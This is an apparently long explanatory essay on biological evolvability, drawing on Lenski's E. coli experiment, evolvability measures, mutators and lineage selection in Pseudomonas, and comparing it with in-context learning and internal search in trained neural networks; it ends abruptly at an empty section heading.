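# The biology of evolvability and what it says about learning algorithms that emerge in trained networks

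## Background on natural selection and network training

Evolvability is the capacity of a population or lineage to produce heritable variation on which selection can act. Biologists began to study it widely in the 1990s, when researchers in several programmes concluded that the kind and amount of variation available to selection needed a separate explanation (Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues, *Evolvability*, 2025). Some lineages vary a great deal in a trait and others hardly at all, and this capacity to vary can change over time.

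Artificial neural networks, the systems behind today's language models, raise a similar question. Training adjusts a network until it predicts well, and the trained network can often adapt in ways nobody programmed, such as learning a new task from a few examples. Whether the two cases share more than vocabulary depends on how natural selection and network training work.

### Natural selection in a flask of bacteria

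The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* shows all the basic ideas of natural selection in a simple form. Since 1988 Richard Lenski's laboratory has kept twelve populations of it, all descended from nearly identical ancestors, in flasks of weak glucose solution. Every day the laboratory moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where the cells multiply a hundredfold until the glucose runs out (Lenski 2017, *What is adaptation by natural selection?*). The populations go through about 6.7 generations a day, and by 2017 they had passed 66,000 generations. The laboratory also freezes samples, so researchers can thaw an ancestor and have it compete with its descendants.

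Heredity in these bacteria is simple. A cell copies its DNA, about 4.6 million chemical letters, and divides, and each daughter gets a copy. The bacteria do not swap genes, so every cell has one parent, and a lineage (a line of descent) can branch but never merge. A mutation is a change in the DNA that the daughters inherit. Mutations are rare in any one cell. In *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025) measured about nine mutations per hundred billion letters per generation in a related laboratory strain, or one new mutation in roughly 2,400 cells. But the population in a flask grows from about five million cells to five hundred million in a day, so at that rate it still gains about 200,000 new mutations daily.

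A mutation does not arise because the cell needs it. In 1943, as Lenski recounts, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed that mutations making *E. coli* resistant to a virus could occur before the bacteria had met the virus. Exposure affected which mutants spread but did not cause the mutations.

Under selection, a heritable difference becomes more common because its carriers out-reproduce the rest. One mutation from Lenski's flasks is an example. In *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment*, Stanek, Cooper and Lenski (2009) traced it to a single extra DNA letter, an eighth A added to a run of seven, next to two genes that help build the cell wall. Adding that letter to the ancestor raised its fitness by about 5%. None of the 51 cells they sequenced from generation 500 had the mutation, but 14 of 31 had it at generation 1,000 and 29 of 30 at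 generation 1,500.

A fitness of 1.05 means the mutant line doubles 1.05 times while the ancestor doubles once. The ratio of mutants to ancestors therefore grows by a factor of $2^{0.05}$, about 1.035, per generation. Starting from one cell in five million, and competing only with the ancestor, the mutant needs around 450 generations to reach half the population. In the real flask, it had other competitors too. When Stanek and colleagues grew cells from generation 1,000 with and without the extra letter in competition, the carriers' average advantage was under 1%, because the other cells had by then picked up useful mutations.

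Most beneficial mutations never get that far. A new mutation starts in one cell, and each daily transfer discards 99% of cells regardless of their genes. Biologists call such chance changes in a mutation's frequency *genetic drift*. A mutation with advantage *s* escapes early loss with a probability of about 2*s*, so Stanek and colleagues estimate that a mutation like the one they studied has about a 90% chance of being lost.

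Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, define relative fitness as any number sufficient to predict how a genotype's share of the population changes over a short period. They stress that this number may not predict long-term changes and applies only to one environment. For example, the extra letter helps on glucose and fructose but lowers its carriers' fitness by about 5% when the only food is the sugar glucosamine.

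A fitness landscape presents these numbers as a picture. Each genotype (each complete set of genes) is a location, similar genotypes lie close together, and height is fitness in a given environment. Selection tends to move a population uphill, and drift moves it sideways or down. The picture is simplified, because a real landscape has far more than two horizontal dimensions. An *E. coli* genome has 4.6 million letters, each with three alternatives, so it has nearly 14 million single-letter neighbours. Researchers can map only small patches. *How far can you go?* describes one such map, for which Papkou, Wagner and colleagues made more than 260,000 variants of a single *E. coli* gene and grew bacteria carrying them in the presence of an antibiotic. Only 6.8% of the variants were viable.

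Whether a mutation helps depends on where a population already is on the landscape, which may also explain an oddity in Lenski's experiment. By Stanek and colleagues' estimate, an average single-letter mutation should have occurred about 30 times in each population over 20,000 generations, and additions to a run of identical letters are more likely still. Yet the extra A took hold in only one of the twelve populations. Their best explanation is that the other eleven had acquired different mutations that made the extra A useless or harmful.

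DNA affects fitness through the phenotype, the organism's actual traits. The genotype–phenotype map is the rule by which development turns a set of genes into those traits. A bacterium has no embryo, so "development" here covers all the chemistry between the DNA and the working cell. The extra A apparently makes a regulatory protein bind less tightly, and the activity of the two wall-building genes falls by about 9%. The evolved cells are larger, and a larger cell has less surface for its volume, so it probably does better by making less wall.

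The map also determines which traits a lineage can evolve. Lenski's flasks have always contained citrate, a possible second food, which *E. coli* cannot take up when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability after about 31,000 generations. The other eleven still lacked it after 66,000, though billions of mutations had occurred in each. According to Lenski, the change required a DNA rearrangement that switched on a transporter gene, and efficient growth on citrate required further mutations elsewhere in the genome. Mutations were plentiful, but under this map hardly any of them produced a cell that could eat citrate.

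### Training a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after applying a simple nonlinear function. A language model is a network that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that might assign "all" a probability of 0.44 after "so long and thanks for". The book also reports that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion trainable numbers and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

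The loss is the measure of error that training is designed to reduce. For language models, it is typically the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the actual next token. If that token is "all", a probability of 0.44 gives a loss of 0.82, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11.

Gradient descent reduces the loss by repeatedly moving all the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces it. In symbols,

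$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

where θ stands for all the weights, *L* for the loss, ∇*L* (the gradient) for the list of slopes showing how fast the loss rises as each weight rises, and η (the learning rate) for the size of the step.

For example, suppose a network has one weight, *w*, which multiplies the input and starts at 1. The input is 2 and the right answer is 6. The network outputs 2, so the squared-error loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16, so raising *w* lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8. The network now outputs 3.6, and the loss drops to 5.76. Further steps bring *w* close to 3. The slope gives the direction of each change, so there is no need to try several values of *w* and keep the best one.

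For a large model, computing the exact slope would require a pass over the entire training set at every step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard alternative, which is to estimate the gradient from a small random subset of the data, called a batch or mini-batch. The estimate is noisy but correct on average. This method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly draws a batch, computes the predictions and the loss, computes the gradient, and changes the weights slightly. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that modern language models mostly use refinements of SGD, such as the Adam algorithm.

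Most language models are transformers, a type of network suited to sequences. Given the input "The capital of Germany is", an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers. Then, layer by layer, it updates each token's list with information from the tokens before it, using an operation called attention to determine how much each earlier token contributes. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) show a case in which the word "it" draws heavily on "animal", the noun it refers to. The network computes its probabilities for the next token from the list at the last position, and "Berlin" should get the highest. To write longer text, the program adds the chosen token to the input and runs the network again, with the weights unchanged.

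A network can adapt to a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. For example, if someone types that 3/4 means 3 April and 9/5 means 9 May, then asks what 6/7 means, the network answers 6 July. Without those examples, it might have answered June 7.

Internal search is computation inside a network that compares possible future steps or answers and selects among them. A driver does something similar when comparing two routes home before starting the car. In a network, the comparison would take place in the numbers passed between layers, before the network produces any output.

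### Short-sighted processes and adaptable products

Selection in the flask acts on current reproduction. A mutation has no advantage today because it would help a cell's descendants adapt faster to a food they will meet in ten thousand generations. Yet organisms look as if something had built them to adapt. *Beyond Darwin*, an interview on evolvability, contrasts them with machines: random changes to a mechanical system either have no effect or break it, while living things often survive random changes and may later use them. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) state in *How evolution learns to generalise* that a capacity to produce suitable variation for environments a population has never met suggests foresight, which natural selection lacks.

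The disputed question is whether past selection can systematically improve a population's prospects in environments it has not yet encountered. Selection might simply find ways of developing that suited past environments and sometimes happen to be useful later. *Evolutionary Connectionism* points out that this would be conventional evolution, without any evolution of evolvability.

Training is also short-sighted, since each gradient step lowers the loss on the current batch and the usual loss has no term for the ability to learn. Trained networks can still learn from their input, and some appear to evaluate future options before answering.

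In-context learning and evolvability are different puzzles, because in-context learning can lower a network's loss immediately. A document that introduces an unusual surname in its first line will probably use it again, so a network that uses earlier text to predict later text gets a lower loss on the current batch. Evolvability does not obviously bring any such immediate benefit. It is more like adaptability under further training, meaning how quickly more gradient steps could make a network good at a new task, which the current loss does not measure.

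### The usual correspondences

Most comparisons of evolution with training start from the same few pairings. *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (2021) models slow change in the genome as gradient descent and a changing series of environments as the training dataset. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) matches the genotype to the weights and fitness to the loss, but it matches the phenotype to the state of the network's neurons, whereas other writers would match it to the network's behaviour. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman adds that in-context learning then corresponds to what an animal learns in its lifetime. Buckman concedes that the analogy is weakened by the fact that large language models hold more parameters than human DNA could store and start a session far more capable than a newborn baby.

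The pairing of mutation with weight update is the weakest. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) offers some support for a link by comparing gradient descent with an evolutionary procedure of small random mutations and selection, on a network with 90 weights. Single evolutionary runs fluctuated around the gradient-descent path, but their average stayed close to it, and smaller mutations gave a closer match. On that account, though, an update resembles the average result of many mutations after selection, rather than a single mutation. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) addresses the related objection that the gradient steers the variation in SGD. It argues that SGD still counts as cumulative selection, though not as natural selection.

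In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025), by contrast, the random initial weights supply all the variation, and gradient descent does the selecting. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) describes this as a single round of selection with no means of generating new variation afterwards. If so, training has no equivalent of mutation. Population size also differs, since Lenski's flasks hold millions of competing cells and an ordinary training run adjusts one network.

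The pairings below are therefore assumptions to test, not results.

| In biology | In network training | What the pairing assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype | Weights | One set of weights can stand in for a population of differing genomes |
| Phenotype | Behaviour | Running a network resembles development |
| Environment | Training data | Data shape a network as surroundings shape a lineage |
| Fitness | Loss, with the sign reversed | A score chosen by engineers works like reproductive success |
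| Mutation | Weight update | A step that follows the gradient can count as variation |
| Learning within a lifetime | In-context learning | Reading a prompt resembles having experiences |

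## What evolvability is and how it is measured

Lenski's populations of *E. coli* began with almost no genetic differences for selection to act on, but they kept adapting as new mutations arose. Whether they were highly evolvable at the start depends on whether evolvability means the genetic differences a population already has or the ones it could produce.

*Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (Wagner and Altenberg, 1996) distinguishes variation, the differences actually present among individuals, from variability, the propensity to vary. The paper compares variability to solubility. Sugar in a dry jar is soluble, although none of it has dissolved, because it would dissolve if someone added water. Variability likewise describes how a trait would change if the genes or the surroundings changed.

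A trait can be variable, meaning able to vary, even if it shows no variation at the moment. Variation shifts whenever a gene variant becomes more or less common. Variability lasts longer because it changes only when the mutation rate, the set of genes or the way the genes interact changes. It is also much harder to measure. Estimating how much leg length varies only requires measuring enough animals, but finding out how much new variance mutations add in each generation takes an elaborate experiment.

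### Does the variation have to be useful?

Pélabon and colleagues define evolvability as the ability of organisms to produce and maintain heritable variation. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, define it more narrowly as the capacity to generate adaptive variation, meaning variation that includes improvements. Andreas Wagner (2022), in *Adaptive evolvability through direct selection instead of indirect, second‐order selection*, also requires the variation to be both heritable and adaptive.

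An early computing experiment shows why someone might insist on the word "adaptive" in a definition of evolvability. Wagner and Altenberg recount that Friedberg tried in 1959 to evolve working computer programs by mutating their code and selecting among the results. The mutations effectively scrambled what the programs did, and nothing improved. Koza later succeeded by swapping whole branches of the programs' structure instead. Friedberg's programs had plenty of heritable variation, so a definition without "adaptive" would rate them as highly evolvable, which seems wrong for programs that could not evolve.

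But whether a variant is adaptive depends on the environment. For example, the extra DNA letter that spread in one of Lenski's flasks helps on glucose but harms on glucosamine. If evolvability means producing adaptive variation, a lineage has a different evolvability for each environment, and nobody can measure it for an environment that does not exist yet.

The word also changes what a theory of evolvability has to explain. A broken DNA-repair gene produces more variation, and it is easy to see how such a gene could spread alongside a beneficial mutation. It is much less obvious how selection could bias mutation towards useful outcomes, and Barnett and colleagues note that this idea is often controversial. The claim that "evolvability evolves" could mean either that the amount of variation evolves or that its bias towards useful outcomes does.

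The broader definition is easier to work with because biologists can measure heritable variation first and consider separately whether it would be advantageous in a particular environment.

### A number for evolvability

For traits such as leg length or egg number, biologists can put a figure on short-term evolvability. They start from additive genetic variance, written $V_A$. This is the part of the variance among individuals that comes from gene effects that simply add together, so that offspring inherit them predictably. Hansen, Pélabon and Houle (2011), in *Heritability is not Evolvability*, begin with a standard equation for the response to selection:

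$$R = V_A \, \beta$$

Here *R* is the change in the trait's average over one generation, and β is the strength of selection, or how much relative fitness rises per unit increase in the trait. They define evolvability as the response per unit of selection, *R*/β, which equals $V_A$.

This cannot yet compare different traits, because the variance of leg length is in square millimetres and the variance of body weight is in square grams. Dividing by the square of the trait's average removes the units:

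$$I_A = \frac{V_A}{\text{mean}^2}$$

If a 1% increase in the trait brings a 1% increase in fitness, selection on the trait is as strong as selection on fitness itself. Under selection of this strength, $I_A$ is the proportion by which the trait's average changes in one generation.

Pélabon and colleagues give a median $I_A$ of 0.23% for 1,665 morphological traits (traits of body size and shape). At that rate, a leg that averages 100 mm would average 100.23 mm a generation later. The doubling time at a constant growth rate is about ln 2 divided by the rate, so the leg would double in length in about 0.693 / 0.0023 = 301 generations. If selection were a tenth as strong, doubling would take about 3,000 generations.

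These figures are useful for comparing traits but make poor forecasts. They are calculated by holding $I_A$ constant for all 301 generations, but Pélabon and colleagues point to evidence that it often changes, because genes commonly alter one another's effects in a consistent direction as a trait evolves.

Many biologists have instead used heritability, $h^2$, which is additive genetic variance divided by the total variance in the trait, $V_A / V_P$. The total includes differences caused by food, weather and luck, which can also be large where $V_A$ is large, so a trait with large $V_A$ can still have low heritability.

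For example, suppose leg length and egg number both average 100. Leg length has an additive variance of 4 and a total variance of 8, so its heritability is 0.5 and its evolvability, $I_A$, is 4/10,000, or 0.04%. Egg number has an additive variance of 100 and a total variance of 1,000, so its heritability is only 0.1, a fifth of leg length's, but its $I_A$ is 1%, which is 25 times as high.

Real traits show the same reversal. These are medians from Pélabon and colleagues:

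| Type of trait | $I_A$ | Generations to double | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 0.23% | 301 | 0.37 |
| Life history (fertility, lifespan and so on) | 0.86% | 81 | 0.18 |
| Fitness itself | 1.28% | 54 | 0.02 |
| Behaviour | 1.95% | 36 | 0.26 |

Fitness has such low heritability that it seems hardly able to evolve, but its $I_A$ implies that it can evolve more than five times as fast as a typical body measurement. Hansen and colleagues liken heritability to a rubber ruler that stretches when it measures something large. Across the 1,465 estimates they collected, heritability accounted for only about 1% of the differences in evolvability. They still consider heritability useful to breeders, who can choose the parents and so control the strength of selection.

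Newer data support them. In *Levels of additive genetic variation vary substantially between species*, Zijmers, Abson and colleagues (2026) found a weak correlation of 0.24 between the two measures across individual estimates, and no significant correlation across species. Species also appear to differ more when measured by $I_A$, with the top quarter at least nine times as evolvable as the bottom quarter, compared with a factor of only 1.8 for heritability.

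### Traits that cannot change alone

$I_A$ doesn't account for how changing one trait affects others. Traits often can't change independently because one gene can affect several of them, which biologists call pleiotropy. Soybean breeders, for instance, have trouble raising protein and oil content together.

Conditional evolvability is the evolvability a trait has left when other traits have to stay where they are. With a single other trait, it equals

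$$V_A \, (1 - r^2)$$

where *r* is the genetic correlation between the two traits. If the correlation is 0.9, only 19% of the evolvability remains, and the 301 generations become nearly 1,600.

With many traits, the loss can be even larger. Hansen and Houle (2008), in *Measuring and comparing evolvability and constraint in multivariate characters*, measured where the veins meet on the wings of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* and calculated how readily selection could turn its wing into that of another species. When every other aspect of wing shape had to stay fixed, only 8% of the evolvability remained in the direction of its close relative *D. simulans*, compared with 44% in the direction of a much more distant species. Even these figures may be overestimates, since unmeasured traits could impose further limits.

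### Three hard cases

Mutators, bacterial strains with raised mutation rates, produce more heritable variation. Shibai, Izutsu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative analysis of relationship between mutation rate and speed of adaptation*, tested whether they also adapt faster. They deleted genes for copying and repairing DNA to make twelve strains of *E. coli* with mutation rates roughly 6 to 400 times the normal rate. They then grew each strain for nine days with each of five antibiotics, continuing each day with the cells that had survived the highest dose. Strains with higher mutation rates generally became resistant faster, but the strain with the highest rate often lagged well behind.

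Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018), in *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, found a similar turning point without antibiotics. Over 3,000 generations, the strain with the highest of four mutation rates accumulated the most genetic diversity but gained the least fitness. So a mutator is more evolvable if any heritable variation counts, but if only adaptive variation counts, that depends on its mutation rate and the environment. Andreas Wagner explains that mutators do best in new surroundings, because once a population is well adapted, most or all new mutations are harmful.

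The mammalian neck is a harder case. Almost every mammal, including the giraffe, has seven neck vertebrae, while a swan has 22 to 25. The mammalian number does vary, however. According to *Breaking evolutionary and pleiotropic constraints in mammals*, about 7.5% of human conceptions have a changed number, and virtually all of these individuals die before they can reproduce. The usual change is an extra rib on the seventh vertebra. *Extraordinary incidence of cervical ribs indicates vulnerable condition in Late Pleistocene mammoths* describes the rib itself as relatively harmless, but the rib tends to occur with major abnormalities elsewhere in the body.

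If that explanation is right, the number of neck vertebrae has plenty of variability but very little conditional evolvability. Development keeps producing variants, but hardly any of them leave the rest of the body intact. The words "and maintain" in Pélabon and colleagues' definition matter here because selection promptly removes these variants. The explanation isn't settled, and *Homeotic transformations reflect departure from the mammalian 'rule of seven' cervical vertebrae* also describes a rival view, in which the fixed number is a by-product of how the muscular diaphragm originated. The limit isn't absolute either, since sloths and manatees have evolved different numbers of neck vertebrae.

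Finally, imagine a flock of genetically identical crows that learn very quickly. If a new kind of nut appears, they soon work out how to open it. But the flock has no additive genetic variance, so its $I_A$ is zero for every trait, and what a crow learns doesn't alter the genes it passes on. The flock still has variability, because its descendants will mutate.

The capacity to learn and the capacity to evolve are separate, and a species can have both. Behaviour has the highest median $I_A$ in the table above. In an ordinary flock, differences in what the birds have learned add to the total variance of a behaviour, which lowers its heritability but leaves $V_A$ the same.

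### Three capacities of a trained network

Like the cloned crows, a trained network has no variance among individuals, because it has a single set of weights, so $I_A$ has no direct counterpart. Only variability can carry over, meaning how the network's behaviour would change if more training changed its weights. Networks can also adapt or work things out with their weights fixed, and it is easy to confuse these abilities.

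Suppose a language model that plays chess well has to learn a version in which the knights move differently. Engineers could train it further on games of the new version and count the gradient steps it needs to reach a given standard. That measures its adaptability under further training, the strict counterpart of evolvability, in which the weights change and the model keeps its new skill. A fair comparison between two models has to use the same data, learning rate and measure of success, just as biologists divide the response to selection by the strength of selection.

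Alternatively, a user could type the new rule and a few sample games into the prompt. If the model then plays the new version correctly, it has used in-context learning, and it will go back to ordinary chess in a new session without the prompt. In-context learning is closer to what the crows do with the nut, and it resembles phenotypic plasticity, the ability of one genotype to produce different traits in response to cues from its environment.

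The nearest counterpart to internal search is deliberation, because it can happen when there is no new rule to learn. In ordinary chess, for example, the model might compare several moves and the likely replies. Writing out possible moves as text and then choosing one doesn't count as internal search, because part of the comparison happens in the output.

Good play alone doesn't show that a model searches internally, since it might have memorized good moves for common positions or might use rules of thumb. Researchers also have to look inside the network for representations of candidate moves, and check that altering them changes the move the model makes.

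| Capacity | Do the weights change? | How to test for it | Nearest counterpart in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptability under further training | Yes | Count the gradient steps needed to master a new task | Evolvability |
| In-context learning | No | Vary the examples in the input | Plasticity, or learning within a lifetime |
| Internal search | No | Find and alter the options represented inside the network | Deliberation |

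The three can work together. A model given the new rule for knights in its prompt might search through moves that obey it. But a network can have one without the others. An ordinary image classifier may learn new categories after a little more training but be unable to learn them from examples in its input. A chess network might search many moves ahead but be unable to take in a new rule. Evidence that training favours one of these abilities, such as in-context learning, is therefore not evidence that it favours another, such as adaptability under further training.

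## How natural selection can favour evolvability

A mutation that only makes a cell's descendants adapt faster doesn't benefit the cell in which it first occurs. Selection can't favour it until it helps a descendant adapt through a later mutation, and it may disappear before then. Draghi and Wagner (2008) called direct selection for evolvability a controversial hypothesis, and biologists still disagree about how much of it happens.

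Selection could still raise evolvability in three main ways. It could do so as a side effect of favouring something else. It could favour mutations that are useful immediately and also make later adaptation easier. Finally, lineages that adapt quickly could replace those that adapt slowly.

### Why the future benefit may come too late

Barnett and colleagues trace much of the scepticism to Sniegowski and Murphy's *Evolvability* (2006) and Lynch's *The frailty of adaptive hypotheses for the origins of organismal complexity* (2007). They say these critics make two assumptions. The first is that mutations that raise evolvability have no immediate benefit, or are even harmful, so drift or selection will tend to eliminate them. The second is that selection among whole lineages could preserve such mutations only under rare conditions, because it is usually much weaker than selection among individuals.

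Mutations are rare, which makes the problem worse. In the *E. coli* strain that Sane and colleagues measured, only about one cell in 2,400 gains a new mutation in each generation, so a gene variant that improved the effects of new mutations would make no difference to the rest.

Experiments with digital organisms show that short-term selection can push mutation rates below the level that is best for long-term adaptation. Avida is software in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) reports Avida experiments that held the mutation rate constant at each of 15 values. A rate of about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation gave the highest fitness after some 15,000 generations. When the mutation rate was then allowed to evolve, populations that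 started below the best rate stayed more than a hundredfold below it. In populations that started above the best rate, the mutation rate fell to that level and kept falling.

Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and the harm to a lineage is immediate. Clune and colleagues had programs with the best mutation rate for long-term adaptation compete against otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The non-mutating programs won all 50 contests in under 40 generations, even though they could never improve.

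Selection did find a nearly optimal mutation rate on simplified fitness landscapes with no valleys or only a narrow one. It failed again when a wide valley separated the population from the next peak. Clune and colleagues suspected that the cause was the wait for a useful mutation, so they ran 250 contests between the best rate and a quarter of that rate. When every program started on the lower peak, the lower rate won 24 contests. When they placed one program with the best rate on the far side of the valley, so that it already had the benefit, the lower rate won none. The objection is therefore strongest when the benefit of evolvability takes a long time to appear.

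### Evolvability as a by-product

Evolvability can rise without selection for it. Genomes contain sequences that cells don't normally express. Selection doesn't act on these sequences, so harmful mutations can build up in them. Nelson and Masel, in *Evolutionary Capacitance Emerges Spontaneously during Adaptation to Environmental Changes*, describe how a change of environment can expose some of this variation by temporarily raising error rates. Selection can then improve the sequences, so later mutations that bring them into use do less damage.

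Nelson and Masel designed their model so that evolvability could not evolve as an adaptation, but it still increased in a fluctuating environment. High evolvability in a lineage with a history of fluctuating environments is therefore not by itself evidence that selection favoured evolvability.

### Mutations with an immediate benefit

Andreas Wagner proposes that some mutations raise fitness immediately and also make later mutations more likely to be beneficial. Because of their immediate benefit, these mutations can spread before their effect on evolvability matters.

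The main evidence is an experiment in which Wagner's group evolved a yellow fluorescent protein inside *E. coli*. For four rounds of mutation and selection, they kept only the brightest 20% of yellow cells in four populations, kept every cell that glowed yellow at all in four others, and applied no selection in the last four. They then selected all twelve populations for green light, keeping only the top 0.01% in each of four more rounds. The populations that had been under strong selection for yellow became green fastest, and their green was the brightest.

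Several of the mutations that spread under strong selection helped the protein fold into its working shape. This made the cells brighter immediately and made further mutations less likely to ruin the protein. By Wagner's account, this second effect provided more than 75% of each mutation's benefit for adaptation, so the gain in evolvability was more than a by-product of selection for brightness.

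However, nobody selected for green in the first phase. Selection there could favour only bright yellow and the ability to stay yellow despite mutations, and the head start in evolving green was a side effect of both. The experiment shows that present fitness and future adaptability can rise together, which removes the problem of delay, but it doesn't show selection for the ability to evolve a new colour.

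Gene duplication may work in the same way. Many enzymes also catalyse a weak side reaction. If that reaction is useful in a new environment, extra copies of the gene help immediately by producing more of the enzyme. They also let one copy evolve while another keeps doing the original job. According to Wagner, about half of human DNA consists of duplicated sequence, so there have been many opportunities for this.

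### Second-order selection in bacteria

In second-order selection, a mutation spreads because of the later mutations that arise alongside it. Mutators are the simplest example. A cell with a broken DNA-repair gene is more likely than its neighbours to gain a beneficial mutation. If it does, its descendants multiply, and the broken gene spreads with them because bacteria that don't swap genes pass on their whole genome. In species that mix their genes, recombination can separate the broken gene from the beneficial mutation.

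The University of New Mexico's *Mutation Rate Evolution* argues that selection for short-term advantage favours mutators in this situation. A mutator gains an advantage as soon as it acquires a beneficial mutation, while a lineage with a lower mutation rate gains only slowly, as it sheds harmful ones. Clune and colleagues found that short-term selection favoured lower mutation rates, but improvements in their programs often took a long time to appear. In the new surroundings where mutators do best, more improvements are easy to reach.

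Lineages can also differ in evolvability even when their mutation rates are the same. Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011), in *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, found an example in one of Lenski's twelve populations, the one in which the extra A spread. They thawed four clones from generation 500. Two carried mutations that would later take over the population, and two belonged to lines that would die out. The eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. Had that gap stayed constant, the eventual winners would have gone extinct within about 350 generations.

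To test whether the winners had simply been lucky, Woods and colleagues replayed the evolution. They started ten populations from each of the four clones and let them evolve for 883 generations, about as long as the two groups had coexisted in the original flask. The first important beneficial mutations increased fitness by about 1.8 percentage points more in the winners' populations, but those populations were still roughly 4.5% less fit than the losers'. After further mutations, they ended about 2.1% fitter on average.

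Two genes partly explain the difference. Both groups had a mutation in *topA*, which affects how tightly DNA coils, but the mutations changed neighbouring amino acids in the protein. A later mutation in another gene, *spoT*, was highly beneficial when combined with the winners' *topA* mutation but gave little or no benefit with the losers'. Useful *spoT* mutations appeared in 6 of the 20 replays that began with winners and in none of the 20 that began with losers. In the genomes that Woods and colleagues sequenced, the two groups had accumulated almost the same number of mutations, 16 and 15, so a higher mutation rate does not explain the winners' advantage.

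The winners may also have gained ground because less fit microbes generally adapt faster, a pattern that Sánchez-Maroto, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic evolvability among single-point ribosomal mutants towards multi-aminoglycoside resistance*, call the "rule of declining adaptability". The winners had more room for improvement, so we would expect them to catch up somewhat. But the rule explains catching up more easily than overtaking, and the *spoT* result gives a specific reason why the winners overtook their competitors.

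The winners happened to avoid a mutation that was very beneficial in the short run but closed off a better evolutionary route later. They didn't win every replayed contest. Selection favoured the more evolvable line once and had no chance to improve its evolvability over many rounds, so it would be too strong to say that evolution had built the winners to be evolvable.

### What lineage selection requires

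For evolvability to become an adaptation in its own right, selection has to act on lineages repeatedly. This requires four things:

- Lineages differ in how readily they produce useful variants.
- Their descendants inherit the difference.
- Similar challenges recur.
- Lineages that fail a challenge die out, and successful ones take their places.

Lineages can easily differ in evolvability. *Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein* notes that single-point mutations can be enough to alter the evolvability of a bacterial population. The requirements that challenges recur and that failing lineages be replaced are harder to meet. If a challenge comes only once, lineages have little opportunity to refine a response to it. If failing lineages only grow a little more slowly, selection among individuals may outweigh any difference in evolvability. It is also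 unclear what would count as a failed lineage when engineers train a single neural network.

### Bacteria that had to keep switching

Barnett and colleagues created these conditions with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which readily evolves back and forth between two forms in an unshaken tube of broth. One form makes large amounts of cellulose and forms a mat at the surface. The mat favours mutants of the other form, which make no cellulose. If those mutants start a new tube, they use up the oxygen in the liquid, and cellulose-makers regain the advantage because they can colonise the surface.

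Each lineage began with a cellulose-maker. After six days the researchers spread a sample on agar, where the two forms grow into different-looking colonies, and started a fresh tube from a single colony of the form that doesn't make cellulose. Three days later they looked for a colony of cellulose-makers to start the next cycle. Because each tube started from a single colony, no cells of the other form carried over, and the lineage had to produce that form afresh by mutation. If the required form didn't appear, the lineage was extinct, and the researchers replaced it using a randomly chosen surviving lineage.

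The experiment had four metapopulations, or groups of competing lineages, with eight lineages in each. They had very different fates:

| Metapopulation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A | A mutator took over, with a genome-wide mutation rate about 300 times the normal rate |
| B | A lineage evolved one highly mutable gene, with no rise in the genome-wide rate |
| C | A mutator took over, with a rate about 350 times the normal rate |
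| D | All the lineages failed, and the group died out at transition 48 |

Replacement was essential. Without it, all four groups would have died out early.

Barnett and colleagues identified 548 mutations in 84 genes over metapopulation B's 80 transitions. Many of the lineages carrying these mutations reached genetic dead ends. Eventually one regulatory gene, *pflu0185*, became the main target of mutation and accounted for 306 of 520 successful switches. In 186 of these, the cell gained or lost copies of the seven-letter DNA sequence GGTGCCC.

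As switching by this repeat became common, the share of lineages that went extinct at each transition fell from 26% to 10%. If each transition carried the same independent risk, a lineage's chance of surviving ten transitions would have been about 5% at the 26% extinction rate and about 35% at the 10% rate.

#### How the repeat works

Cells gain and lose copies of the sequence by slipped-strand mispairing, an error that occurs when two strands of DNA come apart and rejoin in the wrong position. The steps that Barnett and colleagues propose are:

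1. The original gene contains GGTGCCCGGTG. The four letters GGTG appear twice, with CCC between them.
2. The strands separate briefly. When they rejoin, one GGTG pairs with the partner of the other GGTG.
3. The cell copies the stretch between them a second time. The result is GGTGCCCGGTGCCCGGTG, which is seven letters longer.
4. Cells read genes three letters at a time. Seven is not a multiple of three, so everything after the insertion is read out of step and the cell can't make a working protein.
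5. The protein normally breaks down a signalling molecule that turns on cellulose production. Without it, the signal builds up and the cell makes cellulose.
6. Another slip can remove the extra copy and restore the gene. Adding two further copies also works, because three extra copies make 21 letters, a multiple of three.

More copies give the strands more places to slip. The rate of such errors in this gene was about 450 times the ancestral rate with one extra copy, and more than 10,000 times with five. The increase was confined to this gene, so the bacteria avoided the damage that a genome-wide mutator does to the rest of the genome.

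#### How it evolved

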